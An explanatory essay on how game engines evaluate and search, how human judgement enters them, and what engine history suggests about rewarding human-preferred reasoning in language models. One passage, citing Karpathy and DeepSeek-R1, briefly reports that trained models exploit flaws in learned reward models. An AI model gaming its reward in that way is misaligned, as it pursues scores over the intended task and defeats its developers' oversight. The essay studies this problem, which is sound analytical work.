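# What superhuman game engines reveal about rewarding human-preferred methods

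## How game engines work and where human judgement enters them

A game engine is a program that plays a board game, such as chess, Go or backgammon. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Go engines passed the best human players about twenty years later. For decades, engine builders wrote their own understanding of the game into their programs, often with help from strong players. Many of today's strongest engines learned from the results of games instead, and some started with little more than the rules.

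That history is now used in an argument about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models partly by reward. They can reward only a correct final answer, or also the reasoning that leads to it, in which case someone has to decide what good reasoning looks like. Several prominent researchers conclude from games that human taste in reasoning will hold the models back. To assess that conclusion, it helps to know how an engine works and where human judgement enters it.

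### How an engine picks a move

Most engines combine an evaluation of single positions with a search through possible future moves. An evaluation function gives each position a number for how good it is. In a traditional chess engine, that number is a weighted sum. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind's engine AlphaZero, describes how the free chess engine Stockfish calculated it at the time. Stockfish turned a position s into a list of features φ(s), including the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It then multiplied each feature by its weight and added the results, which gives the evaluation v(s, w) = φ(s) · w, where w is the list of weights. For example, if an extra pawn counts +1.0 and a badly exposed king −0.6, a player with both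 stands at +0.4.

Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. A traditional engine lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. It evaluates the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta pruning saves most of this work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once the engine has found one that refutes it. Because the evaluation formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, the engine plays out pending captures and checks before applying it.

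With unlimited computing power, an engine would need no evaluation, because it could search to the end of every possible game. Go has far too many possible games for that. A player has 361 choices for the first stone, and a game can run to 300 moves. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go engine AlphaGo on his own, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that there is no reward during the game, so nobody knows for certain which early move was good until the game is over.

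Newer engines narrow the search with a policy network, a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. In AlphaZero, a single network produces both these probabilities and an evaluation of the position. Each pass through the tree of continuations favours moves with a high probability, good results so far and few previous visits. In match play, the engine chooses the most visited move. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searches 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The policy network compensates by concentrating the search on promising lines.

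AlphaZero's evaluation estimates a position's value, which is the expected final result given how play will continue. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a position that leads to a win 50% of the time, a draw 30% of the time and a loss 20% of the time has a value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Value depends on who is playing. An attack that wins only with twenty exact moves may have a value of nearly +1 for a strong engine and less than zero for a club player who will make a mistake partway through.

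An engine can also estimate value by rollout, which means playing a position to the end many times and comparing the results of each move. If 1,000 games after one move produce 540 wins and 1,000 games after another produce 510, the first move looks better, though with samples of that size a gap of 30 wins could still be luck. The results also depend on who plays the games, because random players and expert players will produce different averages from the same position.

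### Learning from self-play, and measuring the result

Self-play is training in which a program plays against itself and learns from who won. AlphaZero's network starts with random settings, so its first games are close to nonsense. Search picks the moves for both sides, and at the end the rules supply the result z. Training then reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. The first part pulls the value estimate v for each position towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the shares of attention that the search gave to each move. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn gives the next round of training better targets. No person's opinion of a move appears in either target.

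A game yields a single result for all its moves. If White wins after sixty moves, some of them were probably bad, but the result does not show which. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem, and it also arises with language models. The backgammon program TD-Gammon dealt with it by adjusting the estimate for each position towards the estimate one move later. Only the last position's estimate was adjusted towards the true result, which gradually affected the estimates for earlier positions over many games.

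Engine builders measure strength in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences count. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score E of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. The lead D can also be calculated from the score, as D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)). Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test in which a version of the engine with a new evaluation won 24,193 games against the old version, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting each draw as half a point, the new version scored 37,825 points, or 63.04%, which gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6304/0.3696), or about 93 Elo. Ratings are comparable only within the group of players that produced them, and frequent draws in top-level chess compress rating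 differences compared with Go.

### Five places where human judgement can enter

Chess beginners are told to keep the king safe, which usually means castling early and not moving the pawns in front of the king. A builder who believes this advice can put it into an engine in five places.

Human judgement can enter through the input features, the facts about a position that the program receives. Besides the location of every piece, the program might receive counts of the pawns sheltering the king and of the enemy pieces aimed at the squares around it. These counts make king safety easy to learn, but their weight is set in training and can be large or close to zero. NeuroChess, an early learning engine that Silver and colleagues review, used 175 hand-made inputs to learn to predict the results of games. AlphaZero's inputs cover the board and the rules, including whether a player may still castle,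 but include no measure of king safety.

A builder can also give the advice through example moves. The builder collects positions from master games and trains a network to predict the master's move. Masters mostly castle early, so the network will too, although nobody has stated the principle and the records don't show whether a master castled for safety or out of habit. Training a system to reproduce what human experts did or judged is called imitation learning. It can shape an evaluation as well as a policy. Kaneko and Hoki tuned an evaluation function for shogi (Japanese chess) with a million features until the search that used it picked the moves experts had picked.

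A third route is to have masters score positions by who stands better and by how much, then train a network to reproduce their scores. If the masters overrate the danger of an exposed king by half a pawn, a network that fits their scores perfectly will do the same. The scores can also come from a search instead of people. Stockfish's developers trained its new evaluation, a neural network, on millions of positions that a search of moderate depth had scored.

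The traditional method is to write evaluation terms by hand. A programmer might subtract 0.3 from the evaluation for each missing pawn in front of the king, then adjust the figure by testing. The engine's search can outweigh this penalty. If it finds a forced checkmate, the engine will play it even if the first move opens up its own king's shelter, but if the win lies beyond the depth of the search, the penalty may well determine which move the engine chooses.

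The last part is the reward, the number the engine is trained to maximize. In ordinary self-play, the reward is the result of the game. A builder could also add 0.01 for every move on which the king stays behind its pawns, so that the engine is rewarded for sheltering its king as well as for winning. Adding rewards to the final result to guide learning is called reward shaping. Depending on how the bonus works, the engine may learn the same play faster or learn different play.

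The advice is easier to overrule in some of these places than in others. If it is wrong in some type of position, an engine that receives king safety as an input feature and trains on results can learn to ignore the feature there. A programmer who wrote a penalty can lower it after a series of lost games. A network that only copies moves or scores gets no game results during training, so it cannot learn from them where the masters were wrong. A bonus in the reward is harder still to correct through training, because the bonus is part of the standard used to judge play.

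Real engines mix these ingredients, so a general claim that an engine uses "human knowledge" is hard to interpret. The main versions of Tesauro's TD-Gammon, for instance, took hand-made expert features as input, but their reward depended only on who won.

### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

A language model can write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason through an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, as in self-play. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question. A program checked each mathematical answer against the known solution and ran computer code against test cases. A second reward went to answers that placed the reasoning between the required markers, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

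The credit problem also arises with chains of thought, which can run to tens of thousands of words. R1-Zero's training gave each whole attempt a single score, so a mistake in a successful attempt was reinforced as much as the insight that corrected it. A process reward offers a way around this by rewarding intermediate steps during training. But a person or another model has to label the steps, and those labels can mean quite different things.

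A correctness label records whether a step is valid. A progress label records how much the step raised the chance of a good final result. If the model reaches the right answer in 40 of 100 tries starting just before a step, and in 70 of 100 starting just after it, the progress label is +0.30. Rollouts like these can estimate the change in value from a reasoning step much as they do for a chess move. An approval label records whether a human judge likes or recognises the step. The judge may be responding to legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow and check the reasoning, or to a familiar method.

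The labels often match, but they can differ even in school algebra. Suppose a teacher who marks in a hurry expects pupils to solve x² − 6x + 5 = 0 by factorising. The solutions are 1 and 5.

| Step the model writes | Correctness | Progress | Hurried teacher's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So x² + 5 = 6x." | Valid | About zero | Indifferent |
| "The solutions must be whole numbers, so try small ones." | Invalid: nothing has shown this | Positive | No |
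| "x = 1 gives 1 − 6 + 5 = 0, so 1 is a solution." | Valid | Positive | Lukewarm: this is trial and error |
| "Factorise: (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0." | Invalid: this gives x² − 5x + 6 | Negative | Yes, at a glance |

In chess, the change in value after a move corresponds to a progress label, and a coach's approval of a well-sheltered king corresponds to an approval label. Correctness labels have no close counterpart because any legal move is valid, however bad.

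### The argument from games to language models

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Experts' principles are sometimes wrong.
2. Systems that learn to satisfy those principles inherit the errors.
3. Systems that learn from results escape them.
4. Rewarding a language model for familiar reasoning is the same kind of training as teaching an engine to satisfy experts.
5. So rewarding familiar reasoning will limit capable models.

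Tesauro observed in 1995 that backgammon and Othello experts had dropped many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. Programmers who took current expert opinion at face value therefore risked building mistaken beliefs into their programs. A program that taught itself avoided any biases human teachers would have passed on.

The best-known precursor of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward). Sutton argues that AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but in the long run levels off and even gets in the way. In his account, the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts growing amounts of computation into search and learning. His first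 two examples are chess and Go, followed by speech recognition and computer vision. His reasoning differs somewhat from premise 2 because it does not depend on experts being mistaken. He reasons that computation keeps getting cheaper, that time spent building in knowledge is time not spent on methods that use computation, and that the built-in knowledge complicates those methods. The essay is about what people build into a system and does not discuss rewards for steps.

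Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton apply the same idea to rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They criticise relying on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates what the system did before anyone has seen the consequences. This, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They want to use grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured tensile strength for a system that designs materials. People may still supply the reward if they report on consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who rates the recipe beforehand is prejudging it.

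Premise 4 rests mainly on a passage about reasoning in the same essay. Silver and Sutton list ways in which developers have made language models think like people, including reinforcing steps of thinking that match human examples. For this they cite *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues on step-by-step feedback. Much depends on whether the labels in such feedback record a match with human examples, as Silver and Sutton's description suggests, or correctness. They add a thought experiment about inherited error. A system that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from the experts of 1,000 years ago in terms of God. People had to experiment on the world to get past each way of thinking. One of their caveats is that moving away from human modes of thinking may make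 future systems harder to interpret.

According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated in an April 2026 WIRED interview his broader view that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models.

Karpathy (2024) makes a related but distinct claim in *RLHF is just barely RL*, which imagines training AlphaGo the way companies trained chatbots, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People would compare pairs of Go positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a second network, the reward model, would learn to predict their preferences, and AlphaGo would be trained to earn high scores from it. Karpathy expects this to fail for two separate reasons. The first is that people's preferences might mislead, which is premise 2. The second, which Karpathy considers worse, is that training would soon find odd positions that the reward model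 scores highly by accident and that no human would like. This would happen even if human judgement were sound, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of it. Karpathy still considers the method a net benefit for chatbots, partly because people find it easier to pick the best of several answers than to write a good one.

*DeepSeek-R1* deals more directly with reasoning. Its introduction says that models which replicate human thought processes are "inherently capped" by the human examples, and so cannot explore better reasoning that no human would produce. That claim is about copying worked solutions, the second of the five places where human judgement enters an engine. The paper gives practical reasons for not rewarding individual steps. In large-scale training, the model learned to exploit neural reward models, whether they scored steps or final answers, and retraining those reward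 models takes a great deal of computation.

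## Expert principles that engines overturned, and those they kept

The argument from games starts from the factual claim that experts' principles are sometimes wrong. Backgammon, Go and chess all have famous examples, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. An engine that disagrees with experts can also be mistaken, or it may be maximizing something slightly different.

### Slotting and splitting in backgammon

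Backgammon players each move fifteen checkers along a track of 24 points, in opposite directions, by rolling two dice. Two checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent. A single checker, called a blot, goes back to the start if the opponent lands on it. Players number the points from their own side, so their checkers travel from the 24-point down towards the 1-point and then off the board. The 5-point is especially valuable early on because it helps trap the opponent's rearmost checkers.

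With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, players usually play the larger number by bringing a checker down from the 13-point, but they disagree about how to play the 1. Slotting moves a checker from the crowded 6-point to the 5-point, where it sits alone until another can join it. Splitting moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point, which gives them a few more good moves later and risks very little.

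Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, gives the odds for slotting with a 2-1. The opponent hits the blot with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. If the blot survives, 28 of 36 rolls will cover it on the next turn. The slot therefore succeeds at once about 45% of the time (21/36 × 28/36), and a player who is hit loses 20 steps in the race. Experts once thought this a risk well worth taking. Robertie (1983), in *In the Beginning*, surveyed the recent match play of sixteen leading players and found that they slotted every time with 2-1 and 5-1, and 98% of the time with 4-1.

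According to Tesauro, experts had slotted almost universally for thirty years. TD-Gammon, which had learned by self-play, split instead. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion who had played against the program, published its rollouts of these openings. Tesauro reports that a few top players then tried splitting and did well with it in tournaments, and that by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared.

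Robertie (2006) gives a more complicated history in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalling that splitting was the accepted play with 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. Slotting took over when chess masters and other newcomers brought a more ambitious style to the New York games clubs and displaced the old players. Even then, the books were cautious about the slot. Keith quotes Paul Magriel, another world champion, advising learners in 1976 to gain some experience before trying it. So the consensus that TD-Gammon upset was closer to twenty years old than thirty, and the program chose the same play as earlier generations.

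The reversal was also less complete than it first seemed. In *Opening Rolls*, published in March 1995, the same month as Tesauro's article, Woolsey (1995) summarised rollouts from three programs. Splitting was clearly better than slotting with 4-1 and slightly better with 5-1, but the two were about equal with 2-1. Woolsey, one of the highest-rated players in the world, also warned that the rollouts might be biased against slotting. A player whose slotted blots get hit often ends up in a back game, holding points deep in the opponent's home area and waiting for a late chance to hit. A program that plays back games badly will lose too many of them, so its rollouts will make slotting look worse than it is.

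As backgammon programs got better at back games, Robertie writes, all the slotting plays rose in value, and the slot became the top choice with 2-1. In *Snowie 4*, a review of a later program, Albert Silver notes that no amount of rollouts by its predecessors would favour the 2-1 slot, while Snowie 4 chose it in almost every situation. The Gammon Press reports the same preference in a recent version of Extreme Gammon, another leading program.

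| Opening roll | Leading players' choice, 1983 survey | Woolsey's summary of rollouts, 1995 | Robertie's recommendation, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Slot, 100% | About equal | Slot |
| 4-1 | Slot, 98% | Split, clearly | Split |
| 5-1 | Slot, 100% | Split, by a little | Split, by a little |

The differences are small. Keith's GNU Backgammon rollouts measure equity, the average number of points won per game, where an ordinary win counts as one point. With 2-1, the slot scores +0.0088 and the split +0.0045. With 4-1, the split scores +0.0024 and the slot −0.0063, a gap of less than one point in a hundred games. By comparison, a 3-1, which makes the 5-point immediately, is worth +0.167. Slotting with 4-1 wins slightly more games but loses more gammons, which count double. Keith adds that the gap has been shrinking as programs improve, and that the slot might one day be the better play with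 4-1 too.

Robertie attributes the pattern to where the other checker lands rather than to the 5-point itself. A 4-1 brings that checker to the 9-point, from which 30 of the next 36 rolls make a good blocking point anyway, so the player has little reason to gamble. A 2-1 leaves it on the 11-point, where it adds very little, so the risk becomes worth taking. His new rule is that the more of a player's next rolls will improve the position naturally, the less risk the player should take. The experts of 1983 were right to value the 5-point but wrong to pursue it regardless of the rest of the position. It took programs to show this, including later ones that corrected the first program's bias.

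### A double four in the 1988 World Cup

Tesauro's other example is harder to reconcile with human intuition. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. That roll gives a player four moves of four points each. Sylvester moved two checkers from the 8-point to the 4-point, hitting a blot, and two from the 11-point to the 7-point. Three world-class commentators, Robertie among them, approved of the play.

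TD-Gammon also hit, but used the other two fours to move the rear pair from the 21-point to the 17-point. By the principles of the time, this was worse in two ways, because experts regarded the 21-point as a better defensive base than the 17-point and the 7-point as a better block than the 11-point. Yet TD-Gammon's play did better by nearly a tenth of a point per game in an extensive rollout. Tesauro says that most experts accepted the result, and that players had apparently undervalued the 17-point generally.

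TD-Gammon itself played out the rollout, so this evidence has the same weakness as the early rollouts of the slot. Tesauro defends such rollouts by arguing that even programs of intermediate strength had given trustworthy results in most normal positions, by which he means positions without too much contact between the two sides. The margin is also more than ten times the difference between slotting and splitting in Keith's rollouts, so a small bias in the program's play could not account for it.

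TD-Gammon's immediate evaluation of a position was often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. Tesauro explains that the program could still choose well because the positions it compared were so similar. If it overrated one by 0.12, it probably overrated the others by about the same amount, and the errors mostly cancelled. An engine's ranking of two moves can therefore be much more reliable than its score for either.

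### Move 37 and the early corner invasion in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Traditional teaching holds that stones on the third line from the edge secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth build influence towards the centre. Pressing down on an opponent from the fifth line looked too generous because it let the opponent take solid territory on the fourth.

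AlphaGo did this with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, in March 2016. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000.

The number comes from an engine that had partly learned to imitate people. AlphaGo's policy network had trained on human games, so the probability it gave a move was an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play it. Search could then override that estimate. On each pass, the search followed the move with the highest total of

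Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result from the move so far, P is the policy network's probability, N is the number of passes through the position, n is the number of passes that tried this move, and c is a constant that sets how much weight the second term gets.

An invented example shows how the search can come to favor an unlikely move. Suppose c is 5 and the search has made 100,000 passes. A conventional move with a probability of 0.3 has received 60,000 of them and averages +0.10. Its second term has shrunk to 0.008, so its total is about 0.108. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 starts with an average of zero, but its second term is now 0.158, so it gets the next pass. If the result is bad, the search will probably not return to the move for a long time. If the result is +0.25, the move's total rises to 0.33 and the search returns to it. As visits accumulate,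 the second term shrinks and the total comes to depend mostly on the average result.

In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) infers from AlphaGo's design that move 37's high average evaluation came from the value network, which was trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself. Quick rollouts were another part of the evaluation, but the network that chose moves in them had also learned from humans. Training involved a good deal of chance, so another AlphaGo with the same design might never have found the move.

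Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls move 37 decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. But AlphaGo's other moves also contributed to the win, and nobody can replay the game against the same opponent with a different move 37. The move's rarity isn't evidence of its quality either. Google gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win. Move 37 shows that an engine trained on human games can depart from how humans play, but it is weaker evidence about which principle of Go was wrong.

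The early 3-3 invasion is better evidence, because it came up in thousands of games. Players often begin by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point, and form a group in the corner that can't be captured. Teachers advised against invading early because the invader gained a small, safe territory while the other player got a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, and the wall was worth more when the board was still empty.

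AlphaGo invaded the corner early in its online games against professionals around the start of 2017, and it left out a second-line exchange from the traditional sequence. That exchange secured the corner but also repaired weaknesses in the opponent's wall, so leaving it out made the wall less useful. Professionals widely adopted the early invasion, and stronger engines continued to rate it well. The old advice was sound for the traditional sequence, but players had not considered stopping partway through it.

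In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says that players used to treat joseki, the standard corner sequences, as things to complete. He thinks the general lesson of the engines is that a player can break off almost any joseki if another part of the board matters more.

At least one of the engines' unfamiliar habits came from the objective its builders set rather than from a discovery about the game. When AlphaGo was ahead, it sometimes played moves that looked slack to professionals and gave up points, probably because its training rewarded winning and ignored the margin. Lantz remembers taking this as a deep insight, that people had been wrong to try to win by as much as possible. KataGo, a later free engine that Go players now use widely for study, was built to estimate the score as well and use it in choosing moves. Morse says that it no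 longer plays slack moves.

### Rook pawns and sacrifices in chess

New ideas were harder to find in chess, because players had been checking theirs with strong engines for years by the time AlphaZero learned the game in 2017. *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, is the fullest study of AlphaZero's play and draws on a large collection of its games.

One of their themes is the march of the rook's pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board. Beginners learn to bring out their pieces first and leave the edge pawns alone, since these pawns do little for the centre and each push uses up a move. AlphaZero often ran such a pawn up the board until it stood beside the enemy king's shelter. There it took away squares the king might need for escape, and it could cause trouble for the rest of the game, even after the first attack had ended.

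AlphaZero also sacrificed pawns, and sometimes more, for the long-term benefit of active pieces and a restricted opponent, with no immediate prospect of winning the material back. The usual advice is to give up a pawn or a piece only for something concrete, such as a forced checkmate or a quick way to regain the material. An engine whose evaluation function counts an extra pawn as +1.0 tends to reject sacrifices like AlphaZero's unless its search reaches the eventual gain.

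Human players had done such things before. Garry Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that he was pleased that AlphaZero's dynamic style was much like his own. The sacrifices challenged traditional chess engines, which carefully count material, more than they challenged the great attacking players. The rook-pawn advances did change how people played. Top players began to advance their rook pawns much more often, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his style.

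The evidence for either idea is weaker than the evidence from a backgammon rollout. AlphaZero beat the version of Stockfish it faced, but a match result depends on everything an engine does. It cannot show how much the rook pawns contributed, or whether they would have worked as well against an opponent that defended better.

### How typical the famous cases are

People remember and write about an engine's surprising moves more than its expected ones, so a list of overturned principles is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Estimating that rate requires a set of expert judgements chosen without regard to whether engines confirmed them.

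In backgammon, the 1983 survey and Woolsey's 1995 summary both cover the fifteen opening rolls that are not doubles, and by 1995 programs had rolled them out. For eight of these rolls, the players' most popular choice in 1983 was still the best in 1995. For three more, it was roughly level with another move. For the remaining four, another move did better in the rollouts, but Woolsey calls the difference clear only for 4-1. For 5-1, 5-2 and 3-2, the new play was only slightly better.

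The experts' level of agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. On eight of the rolls, at least 98% of the 1983 choices were the same. Three of those eight favourites later lost first place, and a fourth, for 2-1, became a tie. On the seven rolls where the experts were more divided, only one favourite lost. The sample is small and the 1995 programs had their own biases, but the results support Tesauro's point that near-unanimity among experts is not much of a guarantee that they are right.

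Experts also corrected themselves without help from engines. Robertie says that a few years before the survey, virtually everyone played an opening 5-3 by bringing two checkers down from the 13-point. Then one strong player, Jason Lester, began using the roll to make the 3-point, and others soon copied him. Woolsey later found the old play "vastly inferior" in rollouts. Robertie attributes the switch to fashion, but players had adopted the better play more than a decade before engines confirmed it.

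Engines trained without human examples have also learned much of what people already knew. In its first few thousand training games, a version of TD-Gammon given only the positions of the checkers learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving blots and make new points. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play, rediscovered several joseki that professionals had used for generations, although it later replaced some of them with its own variations. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a simple chase that beginners meet in their first lessons.

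McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) ran a more systematic test for chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looking for human concepts inside the network. They chose many concepts that a program can calculate, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, and tried to predict each one from the network's internal activity with a simple linear formula. They did this at different depths of the network and different stages of training. Predictions for most concepts were poor in an untrained network, but many became accurate as training went on, starting with basic concepts such as material. When the researchers fitted a formula based only on piece counts to AlphaZero's evaluations, the weights moved during training towards the values in beginners' books, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns and a rook about five.

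A successful prediction shows that the network contains the information, but not necessarily that it uses that information to choose moves. The method can also find only concepts that somebody thought to test. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts had misunderstood chess. AlphaZero learned something close to king safety without being taught it, presumably because leaving the king exposed loses games. It differed from experts mostly in when it let one consideration outweigh another, much as with the slot.

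### How much people have learned from the engines

Human play would not have improved much if engines had only shown people that they were wrong and people could not follow the reasons. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the improvement in Go. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a modern engine estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own preferred move. They rated the human's decision higher the less its chance of winning fell short of the engine's.

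By this measure, professional play changed little for decades and then improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. The researchers also found that games departed sooner from every earlier game in the records, and that new moves became more common and tended to be better.

Memorising the engine's openings would not explain why moves that differed from the engine's own choice also improved. This is better evidence against simple memorisation than the increase in novelty, because a sequence copied from an engine would also be new to the records and would score well with an engine as judge. Morse's account suggests a mixture. He tells Lantz that professionals still memorise a few long sequences but now rely more on general principles of how engines approach an opening. He also thinks that players at the very top mostly don't apply what they have learned against engines when they face each other.

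In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach machine ideas directly. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse ones, and kept only those that were teachable and new. A pattern counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network chose better moves after seeing a few example positions, and as new if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

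Four top grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles built around these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's answers to positions of the same kind, without any explanation in words, and finally attempted puzzles they had not seen. All four did better in the last round than in the first. The sample is very small, and part of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, the result suggests that the best humans can learn some of what separates AlphaZero from them, even if no human had come up with it unaided.

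### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two. He had started with a handicap of two stones on the board, according to a photo caption in Kang (2026). That article's headline, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, announces a comeback victory over the engine without mentioning the handicap. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention it either.

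Two stones are a large advantage at this level. In an even game, White receives about 7.5 points of compensation because Black moves first. Here Shin had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports an engine's estimate that Shin began the final game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. The 99% assumes that both sides play as well as an engine. Morse tells Lantz that in casual games on the same terms, another engine, FineArt, beats professionals about 90% of the time. By the Elo formula, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, even after the handicap.

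The other conditions also favoured Shin. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo has settings for handicap games that make it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent, and Morse says the organisers had lowered some of these settings.

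Even so, the wins surprised people who follow the game. Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so in the third he gave back only seven points of his original lead. Seven points is roughly the value of moving first in an even game, but Morse believes the gap between Shin and the engine is larger than the one move this suggests. A player with a big lead can give up a few points to keep the position simple. Shin did so on purpose, which he could not have done safely in an even game.

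In the second game, Shin also chose the "flying knife", a long and complicated joseki that fills a whole corner and leaves less of the board to fight over. KataGo played into it, and Shin answered correctly throughout because he had memorised the right replies from KataGo.

Morse has an unusual explanation for the remaining difference. He thinks that Shin calculated variations better than KataGo did in all three games, but that KataGo was far ahead in judgement. A player may foresee two quite different positions, each with a lead of about eight points, and have no reliable way to tell which is better. KataGo's network is much more accurate at such comparisons. The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year, and have talked about turning KataGo's handicap settings back on and letting it think during its opponent's turn.

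## Learning from experts compared with learning from results

Experts' mistakes hold an engine back only if it learns to repeat them. To measure this effect, a researcher would ideally train the same network twice, once on expert judgements and once on game results, and keep everything else the same. Gerald Tesauro came close to doing this for backgammon in 1992, and DeepMind ran a similar comparison for Go in 2017. Both times, the network that learned from results agreed with experts less often and won more games. The reason is harder to identify because that network also had far more training data.

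### Learning backgammon from an expert

Tesauro's first backgammon networks learned from a human expert. Tesauro and Sejnowski's *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* describes a training set of 3,202 positions, each with a roll of the dice. Tesauro, a strong player, scored possible moves from −100 for the worst to +100 for the best. There were too many legal moves to score them all, so he left most blank. Training usually skipped the unscored moves. When it included them, it gave them random scores that were slightly negative on average, because a move the expert hadn't scored was probably bad.

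Positions taken straight from real games made a poor training set. A few principles came up constantly, so the network overlearned those and missed the rarer ones. The researchers had to choose and design positions to cover the principles it had missed.

Their best network won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a conventional program from Sun Microsystems. Its inputs included the location of every checker and some hand-made features, such as the probability that the opponent would hit a particular blot. A network without those features won only about 41%. Human concepts therefore helped a great deal, even when the network was already learning from human judgements.

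Tesauro later replaced the scores with comparisons. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, the network receives two possible moves and learns which one the expert preferred. This worked much better. The resulting program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and also used hand-made features. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), it won all five of its matches at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and became the first learning program to win a tournament.

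### Learning backgammon from results

TD-Gammon had no expert to copy. A single network played both sides. For each roll, it evaluated every position that the side to move could reach, and the program chose the move with the best evaluation. After each move, a rule called TD(λ), which Sutton had proposed in 1988, adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

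The sum runs over every position k in the game so far, from 1 to t.

Here w(t) is the list of weights at move t, and Y(t) is the network's estimate of White's chance of winning. The full program had four outputs so it could also estimate the chances of gammons. The square bracket holds the difference between two successive estimates. If the estimate jumps from 0.50 to 0.60, the earlier one was probably too low, so the update uses the difference of +0.10 to raise it. The gradient ∇Y(k) lists how much the estimate for position k would rise if each weight rose slightly, so adding a positive multiple of it to the weights raises that estimate. The learning rate α, which Tesauro set to 0.1, keeps each adjustment small.

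The last quantity, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far back the correction reaches. Tesauro used 0.7, so the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of that, the one before that 0.49, and a position ten moves back less than 3%. With λ = 0, the rule would correct only the latest position, while with λ = 1 it would correct every position back to the start at full strength, which amounts to training each one directly on the final result. When the game ends, the actual result, 1 for a White win or 0 for a loss, replaces Y(t+1).

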